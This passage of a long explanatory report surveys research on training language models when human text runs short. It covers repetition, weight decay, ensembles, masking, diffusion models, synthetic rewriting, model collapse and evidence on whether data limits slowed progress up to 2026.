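The ratio N/U also explains why earlier studies seemed to conflict over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Larger models do tolerate less when the corpus stays the same, because N/U rises with model size. When Chai and Xiong instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as the models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

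For a corpus of 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves give the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes only 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding compute beyond that raised the predicted loss. Their calculation left out models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, so it does not contradict the Cornell result, where the best model had 2.2 billion parameters and about 0.7 training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong expect further gains to come from such oversized models.

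*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) also estimates how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. In its law, this value falls as the model and the supply of data grow, while Chai and Xiong found that it rises with the number of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong attribute the conflict to the method of estimating the value from a fitted law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the law changes the estimate considerably, and they found no clear trend when they applied this method to their own data.

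The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed each block of text several times in a row before moving on, the held-out loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with full passes over the corpus. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. Repetition became harmful sooner for computer code than for prose. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 epochs of web text gave better results than one at every model size, while 12 epochs of code gave clearly worse results than one.

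They also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, so that the model never saw the same token sequence twice. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it at four or fewer epochs.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so parameters stay large only if they capture patterns that recur in the text. It is a form of regularisation, a class of methods that discourage memorising. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1.

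Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay is far too weak when text is scarce. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for four model sizes on their 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, even at 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule would give for that much text.

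Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty, P, from 0.023 to 0.007, and raising it to 3.0 cut P to 0.0008. But strong weight decay also makes the model learn less from text it reads once. The fitted floor E rose from 1.84 at the usual setting to 2.79 at 3.0, so strong weight decay helps only when the developer repeats the text enough. They compared the two settings on 250 million unique tokens, choosing the best size and number of epochs for each.

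| Compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 (0.35 billion parameters, 6 epochs) | 22.9 (0.35 billion, 6 epochs) |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 (0.7 billion, 5 epochs) | 21.7 (0.55 billion, 6 epochs) |
| 10^19 | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 epochs) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 epochs) |

With the usual setting, the gains stopped at the second compute budget, despite a much larger model and fewer epochs. With strong weight decay, the model could train on the text six times, and each increase in compute helped.

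The advice to read the text fewer times therefore depends on the recipe. The type of text affected P much less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated the study on a heavily filtered set of educational web pages, P changed by only 5%.

### Ensembles and distillation

Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order, so each memorises different quirks of the text, and averaging cancels some of them out. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the performance they estimated for a single, infinitely large model trained with strong weight decay.

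To compare recipes, they estimated the loss each would reach with unlimited compute, then how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The standard recipe already repeated the text, with the best number of epochs and model size.

| Recipe, on 200 million unique tokens | Best loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, larger and larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
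| Larger and larger ensembles of larger and larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite size. The gains for models the team trained were smaller, at 2.09 times for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 times for five such models combined in an ensemble. The best ensemble also beat the best standard model by 9% on average on three sets of questions about science and everyday physics.

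An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training a new, usually smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size reached 3.57. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even a model trained to imitate a single model of the same size did better than the one it imitated.

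The same team reports a much larger gain, 17.5-fold, from further training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight models that read 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6% on average on three sets of mathematics problems. A single model that read the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. But part of the gain came from better settings. A smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the team did not make this change for the 73-billion-token model. Weight decay did not help in this experiment.

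### Hiding part of the text

Another way to make repeated text less repetitive is to hide random parts of it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token in two versions of each passage at every step, one intact and one with some tokens masked. A model that memorises a passage's exact wording does badly when part of that wording is missing, so masking pushes it towards patterns that also hold in other text.

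Masking lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even though the models already had strong weight decay. The loss fell by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. Xu and colleagues estimate that this gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though masking requires extra compute for the second copy.

The improvement on tasks was less convincing. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model without masking did worse than chance and the one with masking did only a little better.

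To estimate the value of masking, Xu and colleagues needed a law for models that have all the compute they can use but little text. Like the Meta researchers who tested the Chinchilla formula, they found that the gains from size and text depend on each other, which the formula does not allow for. Going from 100 million to 400 million tokens helped large models more than small ones, which lack the capacity to use all the text. Their law, called SoftQ, puts both quantities inside one bracket:

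L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

If one of the two terms is much larger, it determines the loss, and reducing the other hardly helps. The constant ρ sets how sharply the main limit on the loss shifts from a shortage of parameters to a shortage of text. Fitted to runs on up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the runs on 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-data law. SoftQ also fitted the Stanford team's runs best.

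SoftQ has no term for epochs or compute, because Xu and colleagues used the best number of epochs for each run. A developer can use it to estimate the loss that a given corpus allows at each model size. Unlike the Cornell formula, it can't show how to divide a fixed budget between size and epochs. For the corpus of 500 million tokens in the earlier example, SoftQ would predict the lowest loss for the largest model the developer could afford to train and tune.

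### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are trained mainly by masking. The model fills in random gaps in a passage, using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a somewhat new exercise from the same text.

Diffusion language models learn less than ordinary ones from a single pass. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models need two to five times as much text for the same compute budget. But they can read the text many more times before they overfit. Ni and colleagues fitted a law to 21,345 training runs, and it implies that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could read a trillion unique tokens about 1,100 times before its loss rose. This figure comes from the fitted law, not from a run of that length, which would take about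 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the effective-data formula to compare diffusion models with autoregressive ones on repeated text, and diffusion did better. Xu and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models. On 100 million tokens, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an autoregressive model of the same size reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the autoregressive one 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the two models were about equally good with strong weight decay. Diffusion still made overfitting less likely when weight decay was weak.

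### From small corpora to frontier ones

Nearly all the evidence on overfitting comes from very small corpora. Lovelace and colleagues repeated at most 800 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues 400 million, and Kim and colleagues 1.6 billion. Meta's Llama 4 trained on 30 trillion tokens, almost 20,000 times as many as the largest of these corpora.

The two formulas for the overfitting penalty come from the same runs and give similar results there, but they disagree widely at much larger scales. Suppose a developer trained a trillion-parameter model for four epochs on all of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text. With the Cornell constants, the three extra epochs would lower the data penalty by 0.002. The simple formula gives an overfitting penalty of 0.0007, so repetition would help slightly. The fuller formula gives 0.03, more than forty times as much, so repetition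 would do far more harm than good.

The fuller formula is so pessimistic because its penalty rises even when the model and the corpus grow in proportion. If both grew sixteenfold, the penalty would rise nearly fourfold. Chai and Xiong tested models across about that range, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, and found that the extra loss depended on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, with almost no separate effect of model size. That favours the simple formula, but only for models thousands of times smaller than the one in the example.

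Even under the simple formula, four epochs may not be safe. A compute-optimal model for 400 trillion training tokens would have 20 trillion parameters, and its overfitting penalty would be 0.014, several times the saving. Both the saving and the penalty are tiny differences in loss, and the formula's constants come from runs that never came close to differences this small. The best evidence at larger scale comes from the 2023 experiments, which covered models with at most 9 billion parameters.

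Two of the findings are more likely to carry over. A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text at every size and budget that Chai and Xiong tested. Models with many unique tokens per parameter also tolerated more repetition, which helps developers who overtrain. The run-out forecast's multiplier of 3 to 5 is therefore more plausible for an overtrained model than for a compute-optimal one.

Under the forecast's formula, making text go 5.17 times as far would delay the central date by about two years, if that gain held at larger scales. Masking's factor of 1.3 would delay it by four months. Kim and colleagues found that their recipes kept about the same advantage from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and they expect it to persist, but the usable web is more than 60,000 times larger than the top of that range.

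Compute is a more immediate obstacle. The largest single model in the Stanford study was 140 times the compute-optimal size for its corpus and read the text eight times, so it took about 1,100 times the compute of a single pass over the same tokens with a compute-optimal model. Such a pass over 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The Stanford method would need more than 3 × 10^30, over 60 times the largest run that Villalobos and colleagues projected for 2028. Developers can use these methods much sooner for subjects and languages with only a few billion tokens of text.

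## Can synthetic text or other media replace human text?

Developers can extend the supply of text by training on existing text more than once or by paying people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the usable public web, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Models write far more cheaply. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Models can therefore produce enough synthetic data, meaning training data that a model writes or rewrites. It is harder to establish whether such data can teach a new model anything that it could not have learned from the human text the data was derived from.

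### How developers make synthetic data

One method is to generate text from scratch. The developer gives a strong model a topic and a format, such as a textbook chapter on the laws of motion, and collects what it writes. Cosmopedia, an open collection made this way, contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by a model called Mixtral. The information in such text comes from whatever the generator learned from its own training text, including that text's errors and gaps. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, says that the method is expensive because it needs a large generator, and that it tends to produce text with little variety.

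In rewriting, a model, often a small one, is told to turn a page written by a person into questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. A filter discards the poor results, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary web text. Most of the facts come from the page, though the model can add other facts or make mistakes. *RePro* (2025) describes training a rewriter with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to its source. By 2025 rewriting had become the dominant method, and the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using it or benefiting from it.

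The remaining method needs tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise many times, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The developer then trains the model on the attempts that passed, so the model writes all the text but does not judge whether its own answers are correct.

### Model collapse

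Training can go badly wrong when models learn mostly from the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter Meta model on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then prompted it with 64 tokens of the collection at a time and had it generate the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that collection, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for several generations.

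The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on held-out articles. Models trained on generated text were 20 to 28 points worse. An early generation of the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled remarks on church architecture. The ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and a model writes the thousand sentences used to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand mentions the fact. The successor then has no way to learn it, and neither do later generations. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues proved that if a bell curve is repeatedly re-estimated from a fixed number of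 its own samples, its spread eventually shrinks to zero.

Both results assume that each generation's text replaces the text before it. In a second version of the language experiment, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that assumption by training models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model. The loss on held-out text rose with every generation when they replaced the old dataset with the new one, but stayed level or fell when they added the new one to all the earlier data. Extra data alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on a growing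 amount of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With replacement, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the original data and all earlier samples dilute each new batch, so generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

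A bounded error can still be higher than the error from human data alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulation had this result. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the loss still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. Their stories were also an easy case, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them in a young child's vocabulary, so the "real" data had few rare facts to lose.

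*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, but it defines collapse differently, as any case in which error stops falling as the dataset grows. In its mathematical model, this happens whenever synthetic data remain a fixed share of the total, and larger models generally suffer more. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a share of one in a thousand can be enough, and also cites a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several distinct failures. The theorems do not contradict each other, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues study whether error grows over generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether more data still helps within one generation. The results also depend on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives standard conditions under which accumulation works even as the human share shrinks towards zero, and artificial examples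 outside those conditions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Web crawls resemble accumulation much more than replacement, because pages from before 2022 are still available and only about a tenth of current pages show signs of AI authorship. Deliberate rewriting differs even more from the Wikipedia experiment, since every rewrite starts from a human page and the developer chooses how much rewritten text to use.

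### Rewriting web pages

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of the web text that developers filter out. They took pages that passed simple rules on length and repetition, and prompted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to work out each page's purpose and write a better version. They kept the tenth of the rewrites that a classifier scored highest. About 82% of the rewrites they used came from pages that a standard quality filter would have rejected.

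They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, repeating text as needed to reach that total. The average score below covers 22 tasks and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Epochs | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the web pages | 34.5 billion | 4 | 0.420 | 32.6% |
| The same, plus an equal amount of rewrites | 69 billion | 2 | 0.445 | 44.7% |
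| Best tenth of twice as many web pages | 69 billion | 2 | 0.425 | 35.6% |

A token of rewritten text helped at least as much as a token of good human text from new pages, but the advantage depended on mixing the two. At 3 billion parameters, training on rewrites alone gave a score of 0.317, compared with 0.362 for human text alone. The large gain on MMLU's exam questions may come partly from knowledge that Llama 3.3 put into the rewrites, since it had trained on vastly more text than the 7-billion-parameter models.

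*BeyondWeb* includes a test of whether synthetic text can make up for missing human text. DatologyAI trained each one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy across 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens, plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
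| 10 billion human tokens, plus DatologyAI's own mix of rewrites | 50.4% |

The simple continuations made up for all the missing text, but the gap was only 0.7 points, and the model that wrote them had seen far more than 20 billion tokens in its own training. The rewrites did much better than real text. Format may be part of the reason. Less than 3% of web text is conversational, and benchmarks mostly consist of questions, so turning pages into questions and answers makes the training text more like the test. Rewriting also packs more facts into each token. Plain summaries of the same pages raised accuracy by 1.2 points over training on the pages twice, almost as much as adding text from Cosmopedia did.

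DatologyAI reports that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on its rewritten web pages needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on ordinary web text. The ordinary text was only lightly filtered, while DatologyAI rewrote carefully selected pages. Compared with Nvidia's set of rewritten pages, the advantage was 2.7 times. DatologyAI sells this service, which is another reason to prefer the smaller number.

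*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a larger Meta study of more than a thousand trained models, also found that mixing matters. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text. When the data budget was large, a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbook-style text generated from scratch gave clearly higher loss on many subjects.

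### A scaling law for rewritten text

None of these experiments charged for the computation spent on writing the synthetic text, or settled whether a model can outgrow the one that rewrote its data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, addressed both questions in October 2026 with a modified Chinchilla law:

L = E(w) + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (1 − w)^s × R.

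Here w is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, D is the number of human and rewritten tokens combined, and R is the number of extra epochs over the human text. The last term is a version of the Cornell penalty for repetition and shrinks as rewrites replace repeated text.

The floor E now depends on w, because a model with unlimited size and data would learn to imitate its training mixture, and the mixture may differ from the text on which researchers test it. The fitted form is

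E(w) = E₀ − a × ln(1 − (1 − p)w) − b × ln(q + (1 − q)w).

The term with a raises the floor as human text is removed, and the term with b lowers it as rewrites are added. With the fitted constants, the floor is 0.806 bits per byte for human text alone, 0.730 when a tenth of the text is rewritten, 0.723 at a third and 0.790 for rewrites alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rewriting the first tenth, and the best share is about 33%. The fitted value of q is at the edge of its permitted range, so the exact drop when the share of rewrites is near zero is uncertain.

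Rewriting a token costs about 4N_r operations, where N_r is the size of the rewriter: 2N_r to read the source and 2N_r to write the new version. The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_r × w × D.

Rewriting a third of the text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model adds about 75% to the training compute of a model with half a billion parameters, but less than 2% to that of a model with 22 billion. The best share of rewritten text therefore rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22.

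Roberts and colleagues fitted most of the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP and then tested it at 10^22. They trained four models with 22 billion parameters on about 74 billion tokens each, with rewritten text making up 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The law had predicted that 32% would be best, and that model had the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte averaged over 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on human text. The forecast was off by 1.1%. The 32% model also predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, though the rewriter was slightly better on average.

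The average hides where the gain came from.

| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code in 100 languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Average of all 16 kinds | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Code accounted for a third of the total improvement, and ordinary web pages contributed nothing. The human corpus consisted of educational web pages with little code, while the rewriter had trained on large code collections. Some knowledge of code evidently passed from the rewriter into the rewrites. On tests of mathematics and code, the best recipe eventually used no human pages, which makes sense if the rewriter is the better source on those subjects.

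### When the rewriter has read nothing else

A leading laboratory has no stronger model to write synthetic text for it. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with a corpus of only 5 billion human tokens. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter on one pass over the corpus, plus 7 million tokens of example rewrites by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. The rewriter then produced many versions of the corpus, and they trained a new model on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

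Mixing human text with rewrites beat repeating the human text at every model size. With compute equal to 24 epochs, the 3-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 1.51 bits per byte when trained on human text alone and about 1.16 when 71% of the text was rewrites. The human-only run had overfitted badly, and stopping it at its best point lowered the loss to 1.24. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest. On general question answering, repetition was better at small budgets.

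A model that has read only one corpus cannot add facts to it by rewriting it, apart from any it picked up from the 7 million example tokens. The rewrites must therefore help by making existing facts easier to learn. A model that reads a bakery's opening hours in a sentence, a table and an answer to a question is less likely to memorise one exact wording. Rewriting resembles masking in this respect. The quality of the rewriter also mattered less than one might expect. Giving a 1-billion-parameter model rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter one closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes at the best mixtures.

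The advantage may be this large partly because the baseline was weak. Roberts and colleagues took the training settings for all their runs from a small model tuned on a single corpus of 2.5 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues had found that retuning weight decay removes much of the damage from repeating text, so a better-tuned run on repeated text might have come closer.

### How much human text rewriting replaces

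Qin and colleagues' formula limits the value of a paraphrased corpus to a multiple of the original's, however many paraphrases a developer makes. In their fit, this multiple falls quickly as models grow. At 20 human tokens per parameter, their constants imply that unlimited paraphrases make a corpus worth 1.7 times as much for a model with 600 million parameters, but 1.03 times as much for one with 7 billion. The larger model is more than ten times the size of any in their experiments.

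The table uses the forecast's formula to show how far each estimate would move the central date of early 2028 if the estimate held for the whole public web.

| Experiment | Human text it stands in for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | at least 2 times | at least 10 months |
| Roberts and colleagues, 22 billion parameters | 5 times (12 times in another fit) | 2 to 3 years |
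| Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | at most 1.7 times | 8 months |
| Qin and colleagues, extrapolated to 7 billion | at most 1.03 times | 2 weeks |

A developer using only human text would need five times as many tokens and a model six times larger to match the mixture with 32% rewrites, which would take 32 times the compute. This is an extrapolation, since nobody trained the larger model.

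The choice of test text probably explains much of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out pages from the same corpus they trained on. The derivation behind E(w) implies that rewrites can never lower the loss floor on such a test, because human text from the corpus already has the same distribution as the test text. Roberts and colleagues tested on 16 kinds of text, many of which their corpus covered poorly, so rewrites had more room to help. The benefit was smaller when they started from a broader corpus.

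For a developer who has already trained on nearly all public text, the factor of two is more believable than the factor of five, and even that result relied on a rewriting model with knowledge beyond the pages it rewrote. Rewriting probably postpones such a developer's data shortage by months. It helps a university or small company more, because they can use rewrites from a much stronger model and so gain indirectly from text they never collected. Those gains still have a limit. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Roberts et al., 2025), a model with 123 billion parameters turned web pages into mathematics material for training models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The gains levelled off at about 300 billion synthetic tokens, and the larger models reached that point sooner.

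### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids the main limit on rewriting, because its training signal does not come from text. For a problem whose answer is known to be 42, the model writes, say, 64 solutions, each a chain of reasoning that ends in a number. A program marks the solutions that end in 42, and training makes the steps in those solutions more probable and the steps in the others less probable. People don't have to write the solutions, which is why DeepSeek's R1 needed so little human writing.

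A model can discover things this way that were not in its training text. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined the winner. Villalobos and colleagues also point to AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems and proofs.

However, each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. By comparison, a thousand-token page that a model predicts with a loss of 2 nats per token contains nearly 3,000 bits, though most of them concern wording rather than anything useful. Developers therefore need a great deal of compute, tasks of the right difficulty, and a pretrained model that already solves some of them, because a model that always fails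 gets the same verdict every time and learns nothing.

The checker limits what the model can learn. A unit test catches only the faults that its author thought of, so a wrong program can pass, and training will then reinforce it. Practice on algebra also does not teach a model when a treaty was signed or how a particular company files its invoices.

Most writing cannot be reliably checked by a program. Two good editors can disagree about an essay, and a business plan may take years to prove right or wrong. Developers can have people judge the writing, which is slow, or have a model judge it, which brings back the problem of models learning from their own output. According to the review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and they often fail to correct an error even after someone has shown them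 where it is. Physical experiments could test answers in many more subjects. Villalobos and colleagues expect models to need this kind of learning to surpass human knowledge of the world, but a laboratory test takes much longer than running a program.

### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much other media could add, by converting images and video into the amount of text that carries the same information. For images, they started from the roughly one to two trillion photographs people take each year. One earlier study found that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image models often use several hundred tokens per image. The researchers chose a middle value of 30, which puts ten years of photographs at about 300 trillion tokens. This is a high estimate of public data, since people never publish most of their photographs.

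For video, the researchers started from YouTube, where users upload 500 hours every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. They counted each second as one image of 30 tokens, multiplied by ten years of uploads, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to cover other sites. They published a total of 1,350 trillion tokens, but these inputs give about 4,050 trillion, three times as much. The published figure matches 10 tokens per second. The researchers consider 30 an upper bound, because people speak at no more than four or five tokens per second and much of the useful information in a video may be in the speech.

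They judged these stocks too small to change the forecast, and the larger figure does little to change that conclusion. Adding 1,650 trillion tokens of images and video, counted at full value, to the effective stock of 300 trillion would delay the central date by a little over two years. With the corrected video figure, the delay would be a little over three years.

Counting images and video at full value as a replacement for text is also optimistic. Language models such as Llama 4 can learn from both, but we can't infer from this how much text they replace. A video of someone repairing a bicycle, for example, may teach a model a lot about bicycles but very little about contract law. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and other media improved learning from both, and they call for proper scaling laws for this kind of transfer.

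Transcripts are a safer substitute because they are ordinary text. If somebody spoke at 120 words a minute throughout every YouTube video of the past ten years, the transcripts would total about 24 trillion tokens, close to the size of Llama 4's training set. The real number is lower because many videos contain music or silence and many others repeat each other.

Video has an advantage over writing because people can produce much more of it if they want to. If the roughly 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 all recorded continuously, they would capture more than a thousand times the current stock of online video in a year, but nearly all the footage would show things like empty rooms and parked cars. Genomics and astronomy data have a similar problem. By the paper's rough estimate, they amount to 10^18 tokens, about a thousand times more than text, images or video, but they are noisy and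 highly repetitive, and nobody knows how much they would help a language model.

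## Has a shortage of data slowed progress so far?

Some prominent people in AI believe that developers ran short of data years before the forecast date. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company, told a machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data do not, because there is only one internet, so pretraining as researchers knew it would end. A month later Elon Musk said that AI developers had exhausted essentially all of human knowledge for training in 2024.

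Musk's claim doesn't fit the published figures. The largest text collections that developers disclosed in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text. Sutskever's claim is harder to test. A developer can run short of useful text well before using every page, if the remaining pages are worse than the ones already used or if text on the most useful subjects runs out first. Pretraining would then improve models more slowly than the scaling laws predict, but until late 2026 outsiders had few measurements to check this.

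### Disappointing models in 2024

Sutskever spoke soon after several press reports of weak results. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told the press that the companies' next models were falling short of expectations, and that all three were shifting effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and to having the finished model do more work on each question. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a year in which the leading labs released surprisingly strong small models but no dramatically better large ones. Anthropic, for example, had promised both a small and a large version of Claude 3.5 by the end of 2024. It released the small one, but the large one never came out under that name. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were writing AI laws on the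 assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to better models, just as evidence was growing that this approach might be reaching its limits.

These reports are good evidence of disappointment but weak evidence about its cause, because a large model can be too expensive to serve, a long training run can go wrong for technical reasons, and a company can use its new chips for other things.

Test scores also fit poorly with the idea that data ran out in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It separates ordinary models from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score for an ordinary model rose from 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 128.8 in May 2024 (GPT-4o), and then to 137.6 by February 2025 (GPT-4.5). The gain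 was less than three points in the first 14 months and nearly nine in the next nine months. Progress in ordinary models therefore seems to have sped up during the months when people were reporting a slowdown. However, the error margins are several points wide, and better post-training may explain some of the gain because the index scores finished models.

In April 2025, OpenAI researchers discussing the training run for GPT-4.5, a very large model, said that for some kinds of data they had begun to be limited by supply rather than compute. Weights & Biases reports that, because public test questions often appear in training data, OpenAI evaluated the model mainly by its perplexity on the company's own code, which it had deliberately kept out of training.

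### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

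In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Both work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

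People have interpreted the same curve differently. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, and said that pretraining had merely become less exciting than reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, noted how little the loss changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning, and thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

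Both are right, but about different years. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled when Sutskever and Musk made their remarks. The public web did not suddenly grow in 2026, so if a lack of text caused the stall, OpenAI must have ended it by finding other data or learning to get more from the data it had.

### Why the curve bent

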